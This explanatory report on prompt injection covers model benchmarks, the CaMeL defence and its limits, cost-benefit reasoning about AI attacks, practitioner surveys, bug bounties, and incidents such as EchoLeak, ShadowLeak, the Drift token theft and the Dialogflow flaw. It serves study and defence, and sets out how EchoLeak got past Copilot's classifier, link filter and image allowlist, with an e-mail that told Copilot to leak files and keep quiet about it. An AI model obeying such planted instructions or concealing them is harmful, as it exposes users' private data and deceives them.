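According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the test was not independent. The benchmark covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and the operation of graphical interfaces, with 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models did so well that the results were no longer informative. The government partners make the comparison more credible than a company's word alone. But if the 1,130 attacks are a fixed set, as the count suggests, an attack designed for Opus 5 could do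 better.

Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which relies on Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model). The true success rate of attacks could still be above zero. If it were 2.3% per scenario, a test of 129 scenarios would still find no successes about one time in 20 (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 5%). The test also covers far fewer kinds of page than the real web contains.

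Results also vary widely with the task. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards on. Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but on a graphical interface attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards. The older model's perfect score in coding may be due more to the test than to the model.

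TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate when attackers typed their instructions straight into the chat, and a higher one when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content. The second route is more dangerous for users because they may never see the attack.

A customer comparing products needs to know who attacked the model, what task the model was doing, how many attempts the attacker had and whether the safeguards were on. Attacks on GPT-5.5, for example, succeeded 20.8% of the time in Anthropic's comparison, but none of 949 succeeded in an October 2026 test by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They warn that this result may reflect the attacks they used and doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would withstand stronger ones.

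### CaMeL: limiting what a fooled model can do

Peters-Gill and colleagues mainly tested CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. CaMeL separates the planning of actions from the reading of untrusted text, so that an injection can't add a new action to the plan. It doesn't try to make the model recognise injections.

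Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the notes of a meeting and send a summary to Julie, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the notes to send them to him too. CaMeL handles the request in three steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but never the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and e-mails the result to Julie.
2. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send anything, even if it believes the attacker.
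3. Ordinary software runs the program and checks each action before carrying it out.

The program contains one e-mail, addressed to Julie, and nothing in the notes can add another. The attacker can still corrupt the summary.

The attacker could do more if the program had to look up Julie's address in the notes, because he could put his own address there. CaMeL therefore labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before sending the e-mail, the software checks those labels against a fixed policy. The policy might forbid sending private notes to anyone who isn't already allowed to read them, whatever address the reading model supplies.

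This protection reduces the number of tasks the system completes, because the planner has to decide what to do before it has seen any of the data. The planner can't handle a request such as "do everything on my to-do list", where the data determines the actions. On 112 professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reduction was 13.4 points.

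Other estimates are further apart. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put CaMeL's original completion rate at 67% on AgentDojo, a standard collection of office tasks and injections. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on that collection succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. SecureClaw is a competing design that completed 59 of those tasks, and its developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison. How many tasks CaMeL completes probably depends heavily on the model and on how much work goes into the set-up.

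In the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL brought no measured gain in security, and the model completed fewer tasks. The argument for using CaMeL anyway is that its guarantee also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. That matters much more for an agent that makes payments than for one that sorts newsletters.

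The guarantee also has gaps. The remaining 0.2% came from groups of agents that pass work to one another. One agent put text from an untrusted source into its message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user. Each agent was using CaMeL correctly, but the group was still vulnerable. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by making agents send instructions and data separately. No attacks then succeeded, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 points.

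Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect in this way. A planner that can't see the screen has to prepare for whatever might appear on it, such as a cookie notice or a failed login. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a version whose plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo's simpler tasks. This version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add new actions but could sometimes choose between planned ones. For instance, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site, because the plan already included a step for dealing with cookie notices.

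Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, point out that CaMeL treats whatever the user types as safe, so it doesn't protect someone whom a fraudster has persuaded to paste in a harmful request. They add that it needs roughly twice as many model calls, and that a company with hundreds of tools has to write and maintain a policy for each. Policies that often require the user's confirmation are also open to the main objection to Meta's Rule of Two.

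These drawbacks may be larger in real offices than in tests. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses tasks that change as the agent works, and some of its documents contain instructions that the agent should follow. Nearly all the defences that had scored almost perfectly on older benchmarks performed poorly on it. Much useful work consists of following instructions that somebody else has written, so strictly separating instructions from data hinders it.

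### Can anyone get rid of prompt injection?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that the defences hold. David C argued in its December 2025 article that the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for language models, because they have no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, like the recovery system that gave away Instagram accounts. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by adding the missing check. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no check inside the model will work every time. He suggests that a business that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be using a language model for the wrong job.

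OpenAI has also said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic comes closest to disagreeing. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that a well-trained model, injection detectors and Claude Code's safety checks together bring the attack success rate down to "~0".

Cherny's claim doesn't really contradict David C's, because Cherny describes how often attacks succeeded in tests, while David C asks whether anyone can rule them out. A very low success rate would still be a strong practical reply, since businesses accept small risks all the time. It would be more convincing if outsiders had attacked the same combination of defences with full knowledge of how it works, as Nasr and colleagues recommend.

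CaMeL is a better reason to qualify the pessimism. The model is as easy to confuse as before, but CaMeL prevents one serious consequence by stopping an attacker from adding new actions to a plan. David C would probably agree, because he recommends safeguards of this kind and cites CaMeL's developers as pioneers. An attacker can still cause false summaries or influence the choice between planned actions, and this may be impossible to prevent while the model has to read text from strangers.

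He therefore advises that when a model reads something from an outsider, it should have no more power than the company would give that outsider. An assistant reading a stranger's e-mail, for example, shouldn't be able to use sensitive tools. Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data, but he says they should distrust lists of banned phrases, which attackers can always reword, and any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. They should also log failed attempts to use tools, because attackers usually have to refine an injection and their early failures may expose them.

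David C worries most about timing. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases and few were protected. Companies are now adding language models to most of their software, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they don't design for prompt injection from the start.

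## How do companies rank these attacks against other security risks?

Most companies that researchers have questioned rank attacks on AI models below phishing, stolen passwords and ordinary malware. Security teams usually compare such risks by expected loss, the average cost of a type of attack over a year:

expected loss = attempts × chance of success × loss per success.

A control, meaning any measure that reduces a risk, is worth buying if it saves more than it costs.

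### An invented example

Suppose that each year a company's staff face 200 serious phishing attempts, and five people try to get crafted images past its content filter. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Risk | Attempts | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected loss | Saved by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing of staff | 200 | 2% | $500,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
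| Crafted images against a filter | 5 | 60% | $20,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| The same images against a system that can move money | 5 | 60% | $500,000 | $1,500,000 | $750,000 |

A $300,000 control that halves the risk pays for itself against phishing but not against crafted images, even though an attempt with a crafted image is 30 times as likely to succeed. If the fooled system can move money, the control also pays for itself against crafted images, because a successful attack costs the company more, although the model is no easier to fool.

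The control breaks even at a loss of $200,000 per successful attack, because half of 5 × 60% × $200,000 is $300,000. It would also break even if the loss per success stayed at $20,000 and the number of attempts rose from five to 50.

A company that can afford only one control should still start with phishing, where each dollar spent saves $3.33, compared with $2.50 for the images. But its phishing figures probably come from years of records, while its figures for attacks on AI may be little more than guesses. Expected cost also doesn't show how severe a single loss could be. Three losses of $500,000 and a 3% chance of losing $50 million have the same expected cost, but only the $50 million loss would be likely to close the business.

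### What practitioners say

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews by Microsoft researchers with 28 organisations. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, though sometimes one person held both roles. All 28 organisations said secure AI mattered to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

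Of the 28 organisations, three said they secured their machine-learning systems and 22 said they did not. The other three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. The paper also says that 25 organisations lacked the right tools, a figure that apparently includes those three government bodies.

Each organisation then picked the attack that would hurt it most.

| Attack | Organisations |
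|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Stealing the model | 6 |
| Reconstructing private data from the model | 4 |
| A backdoor in the model | 4 |
| Finding out whether someone's record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |

These counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so they contain a small error. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, which one financial company mentioned. No organisation chose attacks on the AI supply chain or on software dependencies, the route TeamPCP used six years later to steal passwords through LiteLLM.

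The sample of 28 organisations was small and had no start-ups. Ten were cybersecurity organisations, and most of the 28 were based in the United States or Europe. These organisations had more reason than most to think about security, so the average company had probably done even less.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a larger survey, asked 139 practitioners in at least 26 countries about their most pressing security challenges before mentioning any specific attack. The answers included 21 mentions of attacks on machine learning and 35 of other security problems, such as access control and flaws in open-source software. Another 52 concerned data, but were often too vague to show whether the respondent meant, for example, a leak or a poisoned training set. When asked about the next 12 months, 17.2% of respondents thought an attack on their AI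 was likely or very likely, and about half thought it unlikely.

Twenty-four respondents said that somebody had already got around their AI systems. Grosse and colleagues read their descriptions and sorted them:

- five attacks on machine learning
- six data breaches
- four ordinary attacks, such as the theft of computing power
- nine that were too vague to classify

It is not certain that all five incidents were attacks. Two involved self-driving cars that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In a third, job seekers spammed a recruitment system. In the clearest case of poisoning, insiders who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

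Respondents who knew more about attacks on machine learning worried more about them, perhaps because knowledge makes the danger clearer or because worried people read about it. Either way, the low ranking partly reflects unfamiliarity, since only 28.7% of the sample claimed to know the subject. The share among practitioners in general may be even lower, because the researchers recruited partly through online groups, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks.

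But some respondents had good reasons for their lack of concern, based on attackers' access and motives, which a threat model should cover. Fourteen said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data, and others couldn't see what an attacker would gain.

Both surveys came out before ChatGPT, so they don't cover agents that read a user's mail. The most recent study, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed only 12 professionals, too few to fill this gap. The researchers recruited them partly through posters at a 2023 conference. Five had come across security flaws in machine-learning projects. Participants with a background in security tended to be more concerned about attacks on models, while those with a background in machine learning did not, but with so few people this pattern could easily be due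 to chance. Kakkad and colleagues do not report how participants ranked these attacks against other security risks.

### The case for dealing with commoner attacks first

Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security firm Sophos, defended the low ranking in the 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reprint. He questioned giving priority to adversarial examples when plenty of more common attacks already got past malware detectors. He also thought that calculating the change to a file took a criminal little effort compared with building a tool that could produce many different attacks without leaving the same recognisable mark on all of them.

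This argument is strong for a company that sells malware detection, because a criminal has easier options, such as a standard packing program that scrambles a file's contents. It is much weaker for an AI assistant that reads e-mail, because a hidden instruction may be the easiest attack available. The attacker only has to write a persuasive sentence and may need no engineering.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, ask when a company should pay for a hardened model. Their calculation resembles the 7.1% break-even point for image classifiers, but allows an attack to cost more than an ordinary mistake. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, cₙ the cost of an ordinary mistake and cₐ the cost of a successful attack. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, so its average cost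 per input is

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp.

The hardened model is less accurate by z, but attacks fool it no more often than normal inputs do. It therefore costs

(1 − A + z) × [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp].

Setting the two equal gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = pAcₐ ÷ [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp].

If a successful attack costs a company the same as an ordinary mistake, the most accuracy it could accept losing by hardening a model is p × A, where p is the share of inputs that are attacks and A is the model's accuracy before hardening. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, that is 0.95 percentage points, so the hardened model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the company could accept a loss of 8.7 percentage points.

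Both assumptions about attacks favour the hardened model, and the calculation leaves out the cost of training it. Raff and colleagues estimate that this training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary model. They conclude that most companies should spend the money elsewhere.

They suggest cheaper controls, such as requiring a credit card to open an account or retraining the model every quarter so that old attacks stop working. A company can also have experts check a random sample of the model's decisions to estimate p. If 3,000 random checks find no attack, p is probably below 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). This works only if the experts can recognise an attack, and it could miss a single attack that costs millions.

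Their advice has exceptions. Researchers found that the antivirus product Cylance kept a list of trusted software, and that adding text from the list to a malicious file made the product accept it. The product had to run on customers' computers, so anyone could take it apart and study it. Raff and colleagues consider a hardened model one of the few workable defences in such a case.

Raff and colleagues also rate the main types of attack for an average company. They call evasion by an outsider with little or partial knowledge "realistic", copying a model "solvable" by other means, and poisoning "unrealistic". The order was nearly the reverse in Kumar and colleagues' survey, where poisoning came first and adversarial examples last. The disagreement is hard to settle because Raff and colleagues relied on their own judgment, and the organisations in the survey were presumably guessing too.

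Google's experience weakens part of the rating. Raff and colleagues thought a rival would find it easier to build a model than to steal one, but Google has since reported large-scale attempts to copy Gemini. Gmail also regularly faces poisoning. But Google is far from an average company, and a firm that uses a model to predict demand for garden furniture can probably ignore both attacks.

Microsoft's experience supports the view that simple attacks come first. Its AI red team published *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* in January 2025, and one of the eight lessons is that breaking an AI system doesn't require calculating gradients. Another is that language models worsen existing security risks and add new ones. In one product that processed videos, the team got in through an outdated copy of a common video program rather than through the model. The team also argues that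 no AI system will ever be completely secure, so defenders should aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth. The lessons come from testers working on their employer's products, so they show what was easiest to break rather than what criminals most often try.

### What bug bounties show

Google publishes how much it pays outsiders for reporting different kinds of flaws. The AI rewards below date from October 2025, according to SecurityWeek, and the others from spring 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M exploits*.

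| What the researcher demonstrates | Highest reward |
|---|---|
| Lasting control of a Pixel phone, including its security chip, without any action by the owner | $1,500,000 |
| The same, but without lasting control | $750,000 |
| A complete attack on the Chrome browser | $250,000, plus a possible bonus of $250,128 |
| An attack through a flagship AI product that changes a victim's account or data | $20,000 |
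| Theft of sensitive data through a flagship or standard AI product | $15,000 |

Bonuses can raise Google's top reward for AI bugs to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The top reward for phone bugs is still 50 times that amount.

A reward has to reflect how hard a flaw is to find as well as the harm it could do, so a reward 50 times as large for a phone takeover doesn't mean Google considers it 50 times as serious. An attack on a phone's security chip can take a skilled team months, while a person with no security training might write a successful prompt injection in an afternoon. Google also has to compete with government suppliers and private brokers who buy phone attacks.

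Google's changes to its Android and Chrome bug rewards in spring 2026 show how much the difficulty of finding a flaw matters. Google made the changes because researchers were using AI to find flaws, and it now favours types of flaw that automated tools struggle to detect. The top Android reward rose, while some Chrome rewards fell to a tenth of their former level, according to researchers cited in SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) gives the same explanation. Chrome flaws had become easier to find, though they were no less harmful to users.

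Actual payments are another imperfect guide to how companies rank these attacks. Google paid bug hunters a record $17.1 million in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. Of that, $3.7 million was for Chrome, $3.5 million for cloud products and $0.89 million for AI, according to BestHub's *Google’s 15‑Year Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $81.6 Million, 2025 Rewards Jump 40%*. AI therefore made up about 5% of the total.

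The AI figure comes from a weak source and is hard to reconcile with another figure. In October 2025, TechRadar reported that Google had paid a little over $430,000 for AI flaws in about two years. The two figures must count different things, unless Google paid at least half of the year's AI money in the last three months. Even if the 5% figure is correct, it could mean that AI products have few serious flaws, that few people look for them, or that each flaw earns a smaller reward.

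Google's first rules for AI reports excluded cases where someone used an AI product to do something harmful that was already possible with other tools, such as getting a dangerous answer that anyone could find online (Google, 2023). They also excluded flaws that Google already knew about, and copyright complaints, which have their own reporting channel.

Google also left jailbreaks out of its AI bug bounty program. It explains in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the user who performs it, which makes the harm to others hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks exploit the same flaw, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report each flaw.

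These rules fit the expected-loss calculation quite well, because Google pays for the consequences of an attack. Someone who makes Gemini change another person's account causes a loss and can earn the highest base reward, while someone who talks it into being rude to him does little harm to anyone else. Google may exclude jailbreaks because it thinks a bounty is a poor way to deal with them, so the exclusion doesn't mean that it regards them as harmless.

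The bounties also depend on how many reports staff can read. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its separate open-source software scheme because invalid AI-generated reports had overwhelmed the reviewers, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google's main scheme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023.

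Google's *Expanding Transparency* promises to publish reports of security flaws that earn researchers $10,000 or more and are submitted from 1 December 2026 onwards. Google will wait at least 30 days after fixing a flaw and will leave out some reports from special events. The most serious AI flaws will qualify, so from early 2027 outsiders should be better able to see what they were and compare them with flaws in other products.

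### Does a short list of attacks justify a low ranking?

Companies have recorded few attacks on their models, which is the strongest practical reason to rank the threat low. But the number recorded could be small because few people attack, because companies fail to notice attacks, or because nobody has to disclose them publicly.

Few cases of adversarial images are known, probably because few people attempt them. The phishing pages suggest that most people who want to get a picture past a filter can crop it, blur it or upload another one. Some people will always use adversarial images, but nothing suggests that there are many undetected cases.

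Poor detection is a more serious worry with language models. Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly could not detect or respond to attacks on machine learning, and some of Grosse and colleagues' respondents couldn't tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant give a user a false summary, the result looks much like any other model mistake. Even Meta, which has far more staff and data than most companies, took 44 days to discover that strangers were using its support tool to take over accounts.

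Missed attacks can change a spending decision. In the invented example, the company recorded five attempts with crafted images. If its staff notice only one attempt in ten, the real number is 50, and the $300,000 control that looked like a waste of money breaks even. If they notice one in five, the control still costs more than it saves. The company therefore needs to estimate how many attempts it misses, which it could do by having its red team make a known number and counting how many the staff notice.

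Reporting rules also shorten the public record. Meta told state attorneys general about the Instagram takeovers because intruders could have read people's private information. If the intruders had only got forbidden pictures past a filter, US breach laws would not have required Meta to report it. So the public record is weighted towards attacks that expose personal data and will tend to miss those that only corrupt a decision.

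IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2025 covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% did not know whether they had had one. Of those that reported an AI breach, 97% said they lacked proper access controls for their AI systems.

These figures are hard to compare with the earlier surveys because IBM looked only at organisations that had already had a breach. They would also include a stolen password for an AI application, even if nobody fooled a model. But the 8% are a reason not to treat an empty incident log as proof of safety, and the 97% suggest that many companies could reduce the risk with ordinary measures before buying defences designed for AI.

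The low ranking therefore seems right for crafted images at most companies. For agents with access to mail, money or customer accounts, the short record of attacks is weak evidence that the risk is low, because companies have used these agents for only a few years and may not notice when one goes wrong.

### Why Google expects the balance to shift

When Google published its web scan in April 2026, it gave two reasons for expecting more and better indirect prompt injections. AI systems can do more than they used to, which makes them more valuable targets. Attackers have also begun to automate their work with AI agents, which makes each attack cheaper. Google says these attacks used to seem exotic and difficult, and even a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions reliably.

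In the expected-loss formula, cheaper attacks raise the number of attempts, and more capable agents raise the loss per success. The chance of success could move the other way, because the best models have become much harder to fool. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company's five attempts become 20, the loss per success rises from $20,000 to $80,000 and the chance of success falls from 60% to 40%. The expected loss is then

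20 × 40% × $80,000 = $640,000,

more than ten times the original $60,000. Halving it saves $320,000, so the $300,000 control now pays, even though the model resists attacks better than before.

A more capable agent can also make an injection attack more likely to succeed, because it is better at completing long tasks. A weaker agent instructed to make a ten-step bank transfer might get lost at step four, and the attack would fail.

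Predictions of this kind have been wrong before. In 2020 the research firm Gartner forecast that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples, according to Apruzzese and colleagues. Nothing in the public record for 2022 comes close to that share. Google found a rise in malicious injections, but they were crude attempts with no known victims.

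Google's forecast is nevertheless more convincing than Gartner's because it depends on a change that companies are making themselves. A company that lets its assistant issue refunds increases the loss from each successful attack, even if attackers haven't improved. It can redo the calculation before making that change, using the most the assistant could pay out before somebody noticed.

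## What do clients and users stand to lose, and who answers for it?

A company that estimates its expected loss from an attack usually counts only the money it would lose itself. Much of the harm falls on other people, such as someone whose private messages an intruder reads, or a clinic's patients who type their symptoms into a hijacked chatbot. How well they can protect themselves depends on how they use the AI system.

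| Who | What they can lose | What they control | What they leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use a platform | Accounts, private messages, money | Two-factor authentication, what they type, which accounts they connect | Everything inside the product |
| Businesses that buy an AI service | Company files, customer records, days without the service | Which data the service can reach, and which staff can use it | The model, its filters and all repairs |
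| Businesses that build agents on a provider's platform | The same, plus claims from their own customers | The agent's instructions, tools, permissions and added code | The model and the servers it runs on |

Users have the least control. Two-factor authentication protected most Instagram account owners from the takeovers of 2026, but it did not protect people whose messages were in a hijacked account's inbox. Someone chatting with an airline's assistant usually can't tell which company's model it uses.

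### EchoLeak: an e-mail that Copilot obeyed

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's mail and files to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak those files by sending the employee an e-mail. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past Microsoft's safeguards:

1. A classifier checked incoming text for injections. The researchers worded theirs as an ordinary business request to the employee, and the classifier missed it.
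2. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter overlooked a less common way of writing a link.
3. The researchers had Copilot use the link as the address of a picture, with the stolen data at the end, so that the app would load it without a click.
4. The app accepted pictures only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch pages from anywhere, so it passed the data on to the attacker.

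The employee didn't have to open the e-mail, only to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the message along with internal files. The e-mail also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen a broken image at most.

Microsoft fixed a flaw in Copilot on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. Customers didn't have to install anything, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

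Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to steal data from a product in use. That overstates it, because the only people known to have taken data this way were the researchers. EchoLeak also wasn't Copilot's first leak of this kind. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024, in which a phishing e-mail made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link that the victim had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and about six months later Aim Security had a version of the attack that needed no click.

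A business that bought Copilot could not have fixed any of this, but it could have limited the damage by giving Copilot access to fewer files. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches apparently added an option to block outside messages from reaching Copilot in some situations. An employee who uses that option may get worse answers, because Copilot will miss relevant mail from clients.

Buyers may also be unable to see an attack. In a similar demonstration called ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an e-mail made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool find private data in a Gmail inbox and send it to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request that sent the data came from the provider's servers, so an employer that monitors its own computers might have no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two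 months after researchers reported it.

### Drift: stolen keys to customer records

Drift is a chatbot that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, lets businesses connect Drift to other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Drift holds an access token for each connection, so it needs no password.

Between March and June 2025, an intruder got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder then reached Drift's cloud servers and took Drift customers' tokens. From 8 to 18 August, somebody used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's warning about the campaign (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the thieves mainly wanted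 passwords and access keys that they could use to break into more systems.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The Hacker News later reported that, by September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed they were affected. The true number is probably in between, since not every company that loses data announces it.

The internet company Cloudflare (2025) published an account of its losses. On 17 August, the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's customer-support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to try to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs. The cases held contact details and whatever customers had pasted in while asking for help, including 104 working keys to Cloudflare's service. Cloudflare replaced the keys and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

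Salesloft cut off Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn that it was a victim until 23 August. It told its customers on 2 September, 16 days after the theft. Those customers had not chosen Drift and may never have heard of it. Cloudflare accepted responsibility for choosing the tool, writing that "we own the consequences".

The security firm Sophos (2025) also used Drift, but had never connected it to Salesforce, so the theft put its customers' data at much less risk. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September, so even firms that lost no data had to go without the chatbot.

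The EchoLeak attack works by fooling the model. The Drift thieves never had to talk to the chatbot, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have slowed them down. They could have done the same if Drift had been a plain contact form with the same access. A buyer therefore can't use a supplier's prompt injection test results to judge how well it guards its customers' tokens. Connecting fewer data sources reduces the risk from both kinds of attack.

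Drift also caused far more confirmed harm, since EchoLeak has no known victims. The comparison is slightly skewed against Drift, because victims' logs recorded the use of the stolen tokens, while a successful EchoLeak injection might have gone unnoticed.

### One edit permission in Google's cloud

In July 2026, the security firm Varonis disclosed a flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud service that businesses use to build customer-service chatbots. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains that developers could add their own code to an agent in pieces called Code Blocks. Google ran the code from all the agents in a customer's project in one shared environment.

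Varonis found that the file that executed the code could be changed. Anyone with permission to edit one agent could add a Code Block that replaced the file, and the new version would then run for every agent in the project that used Code Blocks. The attacker could read conversations as they happened and make the agents send messages, such as requests for customers to re-enter their passwords. If the attacker then restored the original Code Block, the agent would look normal in Google's console while the altered file kept running.

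The shared environment could also send data anywhere on the internet. Some customers had set up a Google security perimeter to keep data from leaving their project, but the environment was outside it.

A stranger could not have carried out this attack. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the realistic attacker was a malicious employee or someone who had stolen a developer's account. Agents without Code Blocks were not at risk. Varonis tested the attack only in its own project and knew of no real-world use. Varonis sells data-security products, which may have influenced its description of the flaw as "a catastrophic breach of trust".

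Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. Google told Axios that it had fully dealt with the problem, that it had "no known indication of customer compromise" and that customers did not need to do anything (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026).

Varonis, however, writes that both it and Google recommend checking past changes to agents. The two statements are consistent if Google only meant that customers have nothing to install. A business that wants to know whether somebody used the flaw against it still has to look for indirect signs, such as an edit to an agent at an odd hour or from an unfamiliar address, because the logs it can see did not record the replaced file. Google may have better records, but customers can't check them.

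### What the contracts cover

Cloud providers usually share responsibility for security with their customers. The provider secures the computers and software it runs, and the customer secures its accounts, permissions and data. The Dialogflow flaw did not fit this division neatly, because customers decided who could edit an agent but had no way of knowing that this permission also gave control of a file in Google's environment.

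Providers also promise to pay for some losses, though rarely for those an attacker causes. Google Cloud's indemnity for generative AI covers certain claims that other people bring against a customer, such as a claim that the model's output or Google's training data infringes copyright. Google Cloud (2026) lists services for building agents among the covered products, which could lead a hurried buyer to think the indemnity covers attacks on those agents. It helps a company whose generated picture looks too much like somebody's artwork, but it does not cover the loss if a hidden instruction makes the company's agent leak its files.

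ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, says that Google Cloud's customers must in turn cover claims made against Google because of how their applications or users behave. If a shop's agent leaked shoppers' addresses and the shoppers sued Google, the shop might have to pay for Google's lawyers. According to ConductAtlas, large customers may be able to negotiate an exception, and it isn't entirely clear whether the requirement applies when Google's own conduct led to the claim. The Dialogflow flaw could have raised that question.

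In October 2026, ConductAtlas also recorded that Google had extended its usage restrictions to customers' AI agents. For example, customers may not use agents for "high-risk activities", which in cloud contracts usually means work where a failure could kill or injure someone, such as air traffic control. ConductAtlas's summaries are its own interpretation, not the legal text, so a business would need to check the contract for the exact terms.

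Business contracts also commonly exclude lost profits and cap the provider's total liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm pays $60,000 a year for an AI service and a leak costs it $400,000, of which $150,000 is lost profit. The contract rules out the lost profit, which leaves

$400,000 − $150,000 = $250,000.

The cap then reduces the $250,000 to $60,000. The firm bears the remaining $340,000 of its loss, even if it can prove that the provider was at fault. A larger cap is worth negotiating for an agent with access to valuable data, but a small firm has little bargaining power. It may do better to buy insurance or give the agent less access.

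People who use a free platform are in an even weaker position. Meta's terms for users in the United States have for years limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the past 12 months. Courts don't always enforce such limits, but few people would sue over a lost account.

### Flaws fixed without a public notice

Customers can protect themselves only against flaws they have heard of. Software companies normally announce a serious flaw in an advisory and give it a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. Scanning programs use the catalogue to warn businesses that still run a faulty version.

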